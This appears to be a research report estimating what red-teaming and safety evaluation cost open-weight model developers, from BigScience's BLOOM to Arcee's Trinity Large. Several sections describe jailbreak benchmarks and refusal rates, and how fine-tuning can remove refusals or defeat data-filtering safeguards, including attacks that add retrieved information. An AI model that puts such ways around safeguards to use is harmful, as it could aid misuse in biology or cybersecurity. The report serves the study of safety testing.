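BLOOM's final training run took 1,082,990 GPU hours on 384 A100s. That is close to the total implied by the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which lists the run at 117 days, or 1,078,272 GPU hours for 384 chips. OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used about two thirds as many GPU hours.

Estimates of what the computing was worth differ more. The OECD puts the grant at €3 million. BigScience estimated that the same computing would have cost $2 million to $5 million in the cloud, including preliminary experiments and, according to its card for a smaller version, the other model sizes. A *Nature* article forwarded to a humanities mailing list (McCarty, 2022, *BLOOM*) gave $7 million. At late-2026 rental prices, the final run alone would cost $1.6 million to $3.0 million.

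The estimates probably cover different amounts of work. Le Scao and colleagues attribute 37 percent of the project's computing emissions to the final run, and the rest to earlier training runs, evaluation and other processes. If emissions were proportional to GPU hours, the whole project took about 2.9 million GPU hours, which would cost $4.4 million to $8.2 million at A100 prices. Some earlier experiments ran on the older V100 chip, so the upper end is likely too high.

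### The tests BigScience reported

Le Scao and colleagues list 71 BigScience contributors under evaluation and interpretability, about as many people as Microsoft had testing GPT-5. But most of the BigScience group's work measured how well BLOOM could translate, summarize, write code and answer questions.

They also ran a bias study, which they call preliminary. They gave BLOOM 1,677 pairs of sentences, with a stereotype in only one sentence of each pair, and asked it which sentence was more likely or realistic. A score of 50 percent would mean no preference. BLOOM scored 49.8 percent in English and 50.6 percent in French, and its worst result was 53.8 percent, on English sentences about religion. For toxic language, they relied on HELM, a benchmark that other researchers had run on many models. On HELM, BLOOM was slightly more toxic than average in English, average for bias and among the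 best for fairness.

The evaluations in the BLOOM paper include no red-teaming and no test of dangerous knowledge in biology or cybersecurity. BigScience had few examples to follow, since OpenAI did not begin recruiting experts to test GPT-4 until a month after BLOOM's release. BLOOM was also a weak model by later standards, solving 15.5 percent of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

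Public research grants supported some of the evaluators. If every collaborator was a volunteer or had an agreement with an employer, BigScience hired no testers by the hour.

Le Scao and colleagues lacked the computing time to run even all the ordinary tests. They left out part of SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tasks, because the missing tasks would have needed about ten times as much computing as all the others combined. They had also written prompts for many further tasks that they dropped for lack of resources.

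The paper with the bias results appeared in November 2022, four months after the weights. BLOOM's model card, the document a person downloading the model is most likely to read, contains only coding scores and training statistics. According to a warning on the card, it once had many more results, but they were incorrect and BigScience had released them without the approval of the evaluation group, which is "currently in the process of fixing the evaluations". The warning is still there more than four years later, presumably because nobody was responsible for fixing the card after the workshop ended. The model still gets about 12,000 downloads a month.

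BigScience put more effort into rules than into tests. Its participants included lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists, who could help with an ethical charter and a license that forbids 13 kinds of use. The license gives careful companies a reason not to misuse BLOOM, but someone who intends harm can ignore it.

### EleutherAI's staff and income

EleutherAI began in July 2020 on the chat platform Discord, where Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao gathered people who wanted to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. In early 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open-source language model in the world. Several members also worked on BLOOM.

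EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023. It explained that doing research on top of a forty-hour working week was "unsustainable for most contributors". By then, more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full time. The institute now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators.

EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million in early 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile on a website about nonprofits, lists revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000 but doesn't give the year. That revenue is about $187,000 for each of its 15 staff, which has to cover pay and everything the institute buys. The assets would last less than four months if it spent $2.8 million a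 year.

EleutherAI has difficulty keeping specialists on this income. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired its employees away at three or four times their pay. An investor offered to raise $100 million for the institute if it gave up its nonprofit status, but Stella Biderman, who leads it, declined.

Philanthropic funders such as Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network have given the institute grants. The Decoder named the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda among its first funders, along with Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva. Analytics India Magazine also lists a Google program that gives approved researchers free use of its AI chips. LittleSis, a database of organizations and their donors, records a US Department of Energy grant of supercomputer time.

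### Pythia

The institute's best-known models are the Pythia suite, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for research on how language models change as they train (*Pythia*, 2023). It has two sets of eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 training checkpoints saved for each model.

Training one set took 136,070 A100 hours. The whole project took 544,280, exactly four times as many, presumably because the researchers trained both sets twice. Renting that total would cost $820,000 to $1.5 million at late-2026 prices, or 29 to 54 percent of the $2.8 million in revenue that Holdings lists. An institute of this size could hardly do such work often if it had to pay for every GPU hour.

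Biderman and colleagues tested the Pythia models on eight common language benchmarks, all of which measure ability. The closest they came to a safety test was an experiment on gender bias. They repeated the last 7 or 21 percent of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced bias on a benchmark chosen to measure it. The experiment showed what researchers could learn from Pythia and had no bearing on whether to release it.

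The paper's 13 authors did this work themselves. Some also worked at universities or at companies such as Booz Allen Hamilton and Stability AI, so those employers may have paid for part of their time.

More testing might not have changed the decision to publish. Pythia performed about as well as BLOOM and Meta's OPT at similar sizes, and anyone could already download those. EleutherAI could have used the benchmarks it had already run to argue that publishing Pythia added little danger.

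### What donated resources cannot buy

BigScience's grant was time on a particular supercomputer, which it could not use to pay testers such as biologists. One percent of BLOOM's final run would cost $16,000 to $30,000 to rent, and the same sum in cash would buy 180 to 340 hours of red-teaming at the median rate. Programs of this kind award computing time for research, usually to a project the applicant has described in advance. A collective that decided late to add a large testing campaign might need permission to use the machine for it, and would still have no money for testers.

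Donated computing helps with the automated part of testing, but it doesn't cover the $5,000 to $11,000 for biologists. One percent of BLOOM's training run is 10,830 A100 hours, or about 3,600 H100 hours if one H100 does the work of three A100s. That is more than the 3,100 H100 hours estimated for a small developer to repeat OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, though a model as large as BLOOM would need more.

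A free GPU can also save its recipient money if they would otherwise have rented one. EleutherAI has an income and could spend such savings on testers. BigScience had much less money to redirect, because its support came largely as machine time and work by people employed elsewhere.

Volunteers could in theory replace the paid testers, but only in fields they know. BigScience let any group of three or more fluent speakers add a language to BLOOM if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. EleutherAI trained Pythia mainly on English, partly because its researchers did "not feel qualified to vet existing multilingual datasets". Judging whether a model's advice would help someone grow a virus takes laboratory experience, which few people who join a language-model project have.

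A collective might still find biologists willing to work unpaid, as most entrants in OpenAI's gpt-oss contest ended up doing, though the chance of a prize must have attracted many of them. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain. EleutherAI coordinates its projects mainly on a public Discord server, which it says "does not strongly differentiate between employees, volunteers, and collaborators". This openness helps newcomers contribute, but for biosecurity testing a collective would have to vet a closed group and keep the results from most of its members.

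Testing also has a deadline. The 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 each worked 20 hours within ten days. A volunteer with a full-time job would have to give up most evenings and a weekend to do the same, whenever the model was ready.

### Deep Ignorance: a government partner

EleutherAI got specialist help another way in 2025, by working with the UK AI Security Institute on a safeguard that people can't easily train away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model never learned it. Three of the ten authors worked at EleutherAI and seven at the institute. The lead authors, O'Brien of EleutherAI and Casper of the institute, contributed equally.

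The filter works in two stages. A keyword search passes any document with fewer than two suspicious terms, about 92 percent of the total. A small language model then checks the rest and rejects those it classifies as dangerous. The researchers drew the keywords from 24,453 documents that the makers of WMDP, a public benchmark, had already collected, so they did not have to pay experts to assemble the documents.

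Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU hours, which would cost $7,900 to $17,300 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the small language model used in filtering took less than 1 percent of the arithmetic operations needed for training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one of their models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, would need about 16,000 H100 hours at 40 percent of the chip's peak speed, costing $44,000 to $96,000. The filtering run equals almost a fifth of that rented time, probably because the keyword search occupied the machines without making much use of their GPUs. A developer can skip the language model and reject every document the keyword search flags, but this removes more harmless biology.

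The researchers tested the filtered models by training them, as an attacker would, on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Their other abilities did not suffer measurably. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. None of the defenses the researchers tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with such information.

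The evidence comes from small models and relies heavily on WMDP's multiple-choice questions about biology. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of those questions, and saved the remaining compute for experiments with the filter. It is therefore uncertain whether the method would work as well on a much stronger model.

The project has no published budget. CoreWeave donated GPUs, and the attacks ran on Isambard, a British public supercomputer. The institute's largest contribution was probably its staff's time. If its seven authors each spent three months on the work at a salary of $150,000 a year, that time was worth $262,500, equal to 9 percent of EleutherAI's revenue. EleutherAI had experience training models from scratch, and it gave the project's models the same architecture as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia.

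A collective can't count on such a partnership for each release, since the institute chose a research question that interested it and did not offer a testing service. But the code, filtered data and models are public, so later developers can reuse them for little more than the cost of computing. They have to decide to use the filter before training begins, because it can't remove what a finished model has already learned. EleutherAI now runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, the nonprofit that spent 80 hours testing GPT-5's safeguards.

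## Alpaca, OLMo and Apertus: the budgets of university and nonprofit labs

University and nonprofit labs have widely varying budgets. EleutherAI builds models on less than $3 million a year. Stanford researchers made Alpaca in 2023 for less than $600. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Seattle nonprofit that makes the OLMo models, spent $145.4 million in 2024. Renting the computers that trained Apertus, a Swiss public model released in 2025, would cost at least $16 million.

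### What Alpaca's $600 paid for

Alpaca is an adapted version of LLaMA 7B, which Meta had already trained. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) report in *Alpaca* that they spent less than $500 having an OpenAI model write 52,000 example instructions and answers, and less than $100 training LLaMA on them for three hours on eight A100s. Those 24 GPU hours would cost $36 to $67 at late-2026 prices, so the famous total of less than $600 is credible, though it excludes Meta's original training.

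Alpaca's published cost doesn't include what Meta spent on LLaMA. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's authors, credited LLaMA with much of the model's performance in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The published cost also excludes the pay of the eight authors, who finished in less than two months. If the five students among them each spent half their time on Alpaca for two months, and a student costs the university $50,000 a year, their work cost about $21,000, or 35 times the published figure.

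The five students also evaluated Alpaca's usefulness by comparing its answers blind with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They preferred Alpaca's in 90 of 179 cases. Taori and colleagues wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures for general use, and listed automated red-teaming as future work. They put a content filter on the public demo, then took the demo down because of hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies. At the median rate of $90 an hour, another $600 would have paid for less than seven hours of red-teaming.

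### Ai2's income and staff

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Ai2 in 2014. It publishes its models' training data and code as well as their weights. ProPublica's summary of the institute's tax filings, *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, shows that Ai2's spending rose from $110.9 million in 2023 to $145.4 million in 2024. Almost all its income comes from contributions. According to GeekWire, it had roughly 200 staff in March 2026.

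The outside testing of GPT-5, at $250,000 to $750,000, would have cost 0.2 to 0.5 percent of Ai2's 2024 spending. Ai2 could also match OpenAI's pay for a biosafety specialist. Four of its research leaders each earned more than $740,000 that year, over twice the top of OpenAI's pay range for the specialist job.

But much of the institute's money is for particular projects. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded $152 million in August 2025 for open AI models for science, as Ai2 (2025) reported in its December newsletter. That would average $30.4 million a year over the project's five years. Some of the award has gone into a new computing cluster. Ai2 and Google Cloud also put $10 million each into AI for cancer research.

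GeekWire reported in May 2026 that the institute's main funder, a foundation created under Allen's instructions, now funds individual proposals instead of providing an overall annual budget. With an annual budget, managers could decide late in a project to spend more on testing, but now they probably have to ask for that money in the proposal.

Despite its funding, Ai2 had also lost at least ten people to Microsoft by then, including the core of the OLMo team. Bill Hilf, who chairs its board, had said in March that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit."

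### What Olmo models cost to train

The newest Olmo (formerly spelled OLMo) language model is Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion parameters and came out in March 2026. Ai2's news page lists no later one through November, though in October the institute released new software for training larger models.

Skila AI's *AI2's OLMo Hybrid Trained in 6 Days on 512 GPUs* (2026) puts the main training run at 6.19 days, or about 76,000 GPU hours. The whole run probably took more, at least in H100 hours. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports training on up to 6 trillion tokens, at about the same speed as the previous 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3. An H100 processed 7,700 tokens a second when training Olmo 3, so 6 trillion tokens would take about 216,000 H100 hours and cost $595,000 to $1.3 million to rent. The cloud company Lambda provided computing for part of the run and helped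 prepare it for Nvidia's faster B200 chips, so the six days may cover only that part.

Alpaca and Olmo Hybrid have about the same number of parameters, but training Olmo Hybrid from scratch took roughly 9,000 times as many GPU hours as adapting an existing model to make Alpaca.

Ai2 has published more about the cost of its largest model, Olmo 3 Think, which has 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training and evaluation took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, or 1.38 million GPU hours, and puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU hour. The same GPU time would cost $3.8 million to $8.3 million at late-2026 prices. The $2.75 million excludes the team's research on smaller models to develop the training method, and another 21 days on 224 GPUs for an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think.

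The Olmo 3 paper has 67 authors and the Olmo Hybrid paper has 22. Five of those 22 were among those who went to Microsoft. Nathan Lambert, who led the final stages of Olmo Hybrid's training, also left, as he explained in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. A laboratory that loses more than a quarter of a model's authors within months will find it harder to repeat its tests on the next model.

### How Ai2 tested Olmo 3

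Ettinger and colleagues ran ten automated safety benchmarks on Olmo 3. They used six during development and held back the other four until the end so that they could not tune the model to them. Other AI models graded most of the answers.

Automated tests of this kind cost very little. The ten benchmarks contain about 13,400 prompts, and Ettinger and colleagues ran each three times. If answers averaged 2,000 tokens and one H100 produced 1,000 tokens a second, a full round would have taken 22 GPU hours and cost $61 to $134. Grading might double that cost.

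The tests showed large differences between versions. On a set of well-known jailbreaks, Olmo 3 Think refused 20 percent of harmful requests and Olmo 3.1 Think refused 55 percent. On another set, the rate rose from 26 to 72 percent. The newer version also refused more harmless requests. In one test it answered 92 percent of them, while its predecessor answered almost all.

Only one of the ten benchmarks, WMDP, measures dangerous knowledge. Ai2 used 734 of its questions, which cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Olmo 3.1 Think answered 67 percent correctly, while Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model already available to download, answered 76 percent. This is weak evidence that Olmo adds little danger, because a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. The published scores are also for versions that Ai2 trained for ordinary use, and OpenAI's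 tests of gpt-oss showed that a model can reveal more after someone retrains it for misuse.

The paper credits more than 20 people with work on evaluation, which includes tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but has no separate category for safety. Merrill and colleagues describe each author's role on Olmo Hybrid, and none of the descriptions mentions safety. Some of the evaluators may well have run safety tests too, but the institute doesn't appear to have had a dedicated safety team on either model.

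Outsiders have since tested Olmo 3 more closely. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter model from different stages of training. On one benchmark, the version that had only finished pretraining gave unsafe answers 35.4 percent of the time. The first stage of instruction training cut this to 4.8 percent, but by the end of training it had risen to 9.8 percent. A developer that tested only the intermediate version would have underestimated the final model's rate of unsafe answers by about half. The researchers could do this because Ai2 publishes its intermediate versions. Their work cost Ai2 little or nothing, but it appeared about a year after the release.

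### Apertus and the Alps supercomputer

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025. The larger of its two models has 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest Olmo. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that its main training run took about 6 million GPU hours on Alps, the centre's supercomputer. They call this an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems.

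Alps uses Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. At H100 rental prices, 6 million hours would cost $16.5 million to $36 million. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives dollar costs for some open models but leaves the entry for Apertus blank. Rental prices are a poor measure of what Switzerland spent, since the machine already existed and would otherwise have been running other research. The GPUs used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $750,000 at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

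The Apertus technical report lists 102 people, including 17 in a core team, 12 advisers and three leaders. Most worked at the two universities or CSCS, and two of the advisers came from a law firm. At $100,000 per person, a year of work by the core team alone would have cost $1.7 million.

For safety, Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran five benchmarks and some manual tests. The table compares their choices with Ai2's.

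| What the test measures | Olmo 3 | Apertus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to harmful requests | HarmBench | HarmBench |
| Resistance to known jailbreaks | Five benchmarks | HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks |
| Refusal of harmless requests | XSTest, part of WildJailbreak | None listed |
| Bias and toxic language | BBQ, ToxiGen | BBQ, ToxiGen, RealToxicityPrompts |
| Knowledge useful for weapons or hacking | WMDP | Manual tests |
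| Safety in other languages | None listed | LinguaSafe, in 12 languages |

In the manual tests, testers tried the finished models on chemical, biological and nuclear topics, medical disinformation, claims about private individuals, and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought serious enough to delay the release. If two specialists each spent a week on such tests, their 80 hours would cost $4,000 to $8,800 at the rates for biology PhDs.

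The Apertus team chose not to work on jailbreak resistance because users can train a model's refusals away. It left protections to whoever offers the model to the public. This saves money on safeguard testing, but the published evidence from capability evaluation is limited.

Red-teaming in more languages adds to the cost. Apertus was trained to follow instructions in 149 languages, and LinguaSafe covers 12. Ten hours of red-teaming in each of the 149 would take 1,490 hours and cost $134,100 at the median US rate, excluding the cost of recruiting people who speak the rarer languages.

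Apertus 1.5, an update released on July 24, 2026, accepts images and audio and is better at using tools than the first release (CSCS, 2026). The announcement doesn't give its GPU hours or safety results. Each new kind of input gives testers more to check, since the model may refuse a request written as text but comply with the same request in an image.

The team plans version 2.0 for 2027, according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. The article also quotes an engineer at Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus, who estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models. If so, the team could have used the cheapest of OpenAI's gpt-oss methods, which is to show that stronger open-weight models are already available.

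### How academic money reaches a project

In one of GPT-5's red-teaming campaigns, 19 biologists spent a total of 380 hours attacking the model. A university laboratory that repeated the campaign on its own model would pay the biologists $19,000 to $42,000. Most university laboratories that can train a model manage more money than that, but they can't always spend it on testers.

Much of the laboratory's resources is computing time, usually granted as hours on a particular machine, as it was for BLOOM. Ettinger and colleagues thank Microsoft's cloud service, the Oak Ridge supercomputing center, and a national program that shares AI resources with researchers. Smaller projects also receive allocations. *OpenMHC* (2026), a study of models for data from wearable devices, used Google's Gemini model for work that would have cost about $3,400 at list price. The researchers paid nothing because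 Google gave them a research allocation, but they couldn't have spent that $3,400 on anything else.

A large allocation of supercomputer time could cover even OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which took the equivalent of about 233,000 H100 hours, or 4 percent of Apertus's main run. A supercomputing center might grant that much time, but it has other users to consider. Apertus already takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Swissinfo that this is a matter of debate.

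The biologists' pay has to come from a grant, which under US federal rules can cover only costs that are reasonable and necessary for the funded project. A researcher has to ask the agency before changing the project's scope. A laboratory that planned for testing can include the biologists in its original budget, but it may have trouble justifying them later if the grant was for something else, such as translation research.

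Universities also add an overhead charge to most grants. With a 50 percent charge, the biologists would cost the grant $28,500 to $63,000. Nonprofits that spend $1 million or more of federal money a year must also submit to an audit. ProPublica gives the earlier threshold of $750,000. These nonprofits can still spend money on red-teaming, but someone has to keep records for the audit.

Students do much of the work, and they leave when they graduate. Two engineers who had run a modest version of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests could test the next model in two weeks instead of eight. If both have left and their successors have to start again, the second round costs about $35,000 more. Good documentation reduces this loss, but a doctoral student has little reason to spend a month writing it. Biosecurity tests are even less attractive to students if the results are too sensitive to publish, because their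 careers depend on publications.

### Ethics boards and biology departments

In the United States, an ethics board has to review most federally funded research on human subjects, meaning people the researchers collect data about. The 19 biologists might not count as subjects, since the laboratory would be studying the model. An uplift study does have human subjects because it measures how well people perform. The board looks at the risks to participants, their pay and how the researchers will protect their data. Approval often takes weeks, but a laboratory can avoid adding them to its testing window by applying while the model is still training.

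The boards are also an advantage, because a university already has one and its researchers know how to use it, while a startup has to pay an outside board and learn the procedure. The same is true of the committees that oversee work with genetically modified organisms. The Active Site trial needed a laboratory, ethical approval and more than a hundred people who knew little biology. A large university has teaching laboratories that are often empty in summer, and thousands of students who might take part.

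These assets remove only part of the cost of an uplift study. Participants' pay alone probably came to between $477,000 and $765,000 in the Active Site trial, and a free laboratory would not reduce it. A desk-based study is more realistic. Paying fifty students $40 an hour for 16 hours each would cost $32,000, although a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

A biology department helps most with ordinary red-teaming and capability evaluation. A computer scientist can ask a biologist on campus whether a model's advice on growing cells is any good, and the biologist probably knows who else to trust. EPFL and ETH Zurich have large life-science departments. Ai2 has no such department, but it works with cancer researchers at Fred Hutch and Providence Swedish, and several Olmo authors also hold posts at the University of Washington.

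Someone still pays for the colleague's time, even if the laboratory isn't billed for it. A biologist whose salary comes from a grant for cancer research can't charge two weeks of red-teaming to that grant. This hardly matters for an afternoon's advice, but a laboratory that needed 20 hours each from 19 people would probably have to pay them or offer them co-authorship of a paper.

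## Arcee, Prime Intellect and Nous Research: the budgets of startups

A startup can pay a biologist without asking a grant agency first, but its money also has to cover salaries and computing until it finds more investors or enough customers. Arcee AI, which released a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model in January 2026, had $30 million in the bank when it decided to build its own models, and spent about $20 million on them.

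### Funding and staff

Mark McQuade, an early employee of Hugging Face, founded Arcee in 2023. At first the company adapted existing models. In 2025, as Meta was backing away from open-weight models, McQuade decided to train one from scratch with "65% to 70% of our capital", as he told Garfinkle (2026) in *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*. That left the company $9 million to $10.5 million.

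Reports differ on how much Arcee had raised by then. VentureBeat put the total at $29.5 million shortly before the launch, but at just under $50 million in a later article. The larger figure fits better with $30 million in the bank, since Arcee must already have spent some of what it had raised. The later article also gives a staff of 30, while AIChief's *Why I'm championing tiny open-source AI model maker Arcee*, which repeats a TechCrunch story, gives 26. The model's technical report credits 29 people at Arcee, so 30 is probably closer.

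According to *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, McQuade said that almost all the leading venture capital firms had turned Arcee down. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company closed a round in September 2026 that valued it at more than $1 billion. A source told Garfinkle that the round raised at least $150 million. The money arrived eight months after the first release of Trinity Large, too late to pay for testing it.

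Prime Intellect managed the GPU clusters on which Arcee trained, and it also trains its own models. According to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026), it raised $130 million in July 2026, for a total of over $150 million, and says its revenue exceeds $100 million a year. Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* calls it a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI computing. Much of the company's revenue presumably goes toward chips, so it is a poor guide to what Prime Intellect could spend on testers.

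Nous Research grew out of an open-source community, as EleutherAI did, and became a company in 2023. *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿* (茄子, 2026) reports that the company had raised $65 million to $70 million before 2026. In October it raised another $90 million, which its chief executive called "modest in modern fundraising" (Dina, 2026, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*). Investors were backing Hermes Agent, software that carries out tasks for its users, so only part of the money may go to models.

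Nous published the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* in August 2025, and Prime Intellect published its technical report, *INTELLECT-3*, that December. Both companies built on models that others had trained.

| Company | Open-weight model | Starting point | Funds raised by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arcee | Trinity-Large-Thinking, April 2026 | None; trained from scratch | About $200 million or more |
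| Prime Intellect | INTELLECT-3, late 2025 | GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Over $150 million |
| Nous Research | Hermes 4, August 2025 | Llama 3.1, from Meta, for the largest version | $155 million to $160 million |

### What Arcee's $20 million paid for

Arcee says it spent $20 million on its entire 2025 line-up of models, including salaries, computing, data, infrastructure and operations. VentureBeat reports that the company committed that sum to a single 33-day training run. Arcee knows its own spending, and Garfinkle also reports that the money paid for four models, so the run itself must have cost much less than $20 million.

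The run took about 1.62 million GPU hours on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. If it used a quarter to a half of the budget, it cost $5 million to $10 million, or $3.08 to $6.17 per GPU hour. Those shares are guesses, but the resulting prices are plausible for a chip that VentureBeat describes as twice as fast as Nvidia's previous generation.

Arcee had uses for the rest of the money, including salaries and two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini. Thirty people at $150,000 a year would cost $2.25 million over six months, about the time Arcee took to build its training team, according to Interconnects. At six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, training both smaller models needed about 18 percent as much computing as training Trinity Large.

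Some of the computing went to failed training runs. Trinity Large contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In the first runs some experts became overloaded, others collapsed, and the model stopped improving. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that they made six changes at once because they had so little time. The next run worked, but they never found out which changes had fixed the problem.

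Arcee's partner DatologyAI prepared all of Arcee's training data and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. The technical report credits 30 people at DatologyAI, the same number as Arcee employs.

### Why DeepSeek is not a small developer

Garfinkle compares Arcee's $20 million with reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for under $6 million. The two figures measure different things. DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying 2.79 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries. The model's technical report has nearly 200 authors, and paying each of them only $50,000 for a year would cost about $10 million.

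The final training run is only part of what a developer spends on a model. The developer has already paid for smaller trial models, discarded data and failed runs. It also needs a cluster large enough for the final run, and if it buys the chips, it pays for them up front. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million, although one run might use them for only a month or two. Judged by the $6 million alone, DeepSeek would seem poorer than Arcee.

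DeepSeek has the backing of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised more than $1 billion in a single round in 2024, and the French company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in 2025. All three publish weights, but they could easily afford outside testing on the scale of GPT-5's, at $250,000 to $750,000, so how much they test depends mostly on their priorities. Arcee, Prime Intellect and Nous are approaching that position now that each has raised more than $150 million, so the period before their latest rounds is a better guide to what a small startup can do.

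### The tests Arcee reported

Sirovatka and colleagues tested the base version of Trinity Large on ten benchmarks covering code, mathematics, common sense, knowledge and reasoning. They tested Trinity-Large-Preview, the version Arcee released in January 2026, on five. One of the five, SimpleQA, checks whether a model answers short factual questions correctly, so it is little help in judging how the model could be misused. They also measured how quickly the model produces text.

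Arcee's technical report describes no red-teaming, no tests of refusals and no evaluation of dangerous knowledge in biology or cybersecurity. It lists nobody as working on safety and no outside testers. Arcee may still have done such work without reporting it, and the report doesn't show what Prime Intellect or Nous did with their own models.

Arcee had little time for any testing. VentureBeat reported the planned January launch while Trinity Large was still training, so Arcee had set the month before anyone could know what the finished model could do. Arcee used most of its cluster time for the first stage of training and kept the later stages short. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the model's Hugging Face card, instruction training used 20 billion tokens, compared with 17 trillion in the first stage. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests during the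 later stages, so keeping them short may weaken its refusals.

Arcee also released "TrueBase", a copy of the model saved after 10 trillion tokens and before any instruction training. It has not been trained to refuse requests, so testing its refusals would be pointless. Testers would have to measure its dangerous knowledge instead, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

According to VentureBeat, great effort went into keeping copyrighted books and material with unclear licenses out of the training data, which reassures business customers. The technical report mentions no similar filter for dangerous biology, though DatologyAI may have applied one. The filter that EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2025 would have been cheapest to add while DatologyAI was already sorting the data.

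### A month of testing for Trinity Large

Arcee could have delayed the Preview for a month to test it. The modest version of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests would cost $60,000 to $76,000 for a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token. Trinity Large uses 13 billion, so testing it would take about two and a half times as much computing and cost an estimated $73,000 to $104,000. That includes $46,000 for engineers, and four of them could finish the work in a month.

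Waiting costs more than testing, as the next table shows for a delay of 30 days.

| What Arcee would pay or lose | Amount | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | $73,000 to $104,000 | Four engineers, existing tests, some help from biologists |
| Salaries | $375,000 | 30 employees at $150,000 a year, including the four engineers |
| Idle computing | $4.5 million to $9.1 million | Arcee keeps all 2,048 GPUs |
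| Lost sales | Up to $2.2 million | Every day as busy as the Preview's peak days |

Arcee did not need to keep its cluster for testing. A month of idle computing would, at the higher estimate, have used up roughly all the money it had left, but testers could have used a single machine with eight H200 chips, like the one on which Sirovatka and colleagues measured the model's speed. Running eight GPUs for 30 days takes 5,760 GPU-hours, which would cost $16,000 to $35,000 at H100 prices and somewhat more for H200s.

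If the testers had found a flaw, Arcee would have needed a large cluster again to retrain the model, but retraining would have cost much less than the original run. Repeating the instruction training on 20 billion tokens would have taken about 1,900 B300 hours if the chips worked as efficiently as before, and cost $6,000 to $12,000. Even if it had taken five times as long, it would have cost less than a week of Arcee's payroll. The harder part might have been getting 2,000 new chips at short notice, or adapting the software to run on fewer. A company like Prime Intellect has an easier time because it can rent its idle chips to customers and take some back when it needs them.

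The salaries in the table overstate the loss, because most of Arcee's employees could have spent the month working on the next version, as they did anyway. That version, Trinity-Large-Thinking, writes out its reasoning before it answers and was released in April. If four engineers did the testing and everyone else carried on, the extra salary cost would be the $46,000 already in the first row. Without a reliable headcount for Prime Intellect or Nous, we can only add $125,000 a month for every ten employees who have to wait.

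The sales figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The Preview handled 80.6 billion tokens there on March 1, 2026, and was the most used open model in the United States. Arcee later charged $0.90 per million output tokens for the Thinking version. At that price, the day's traffic would bring in $73,000, or $2.2 million over 30 such days. The true loss would be far smaller because most days were quieter, companies usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, anyone can host an open-weight model and keep the income, and running the model costs money.

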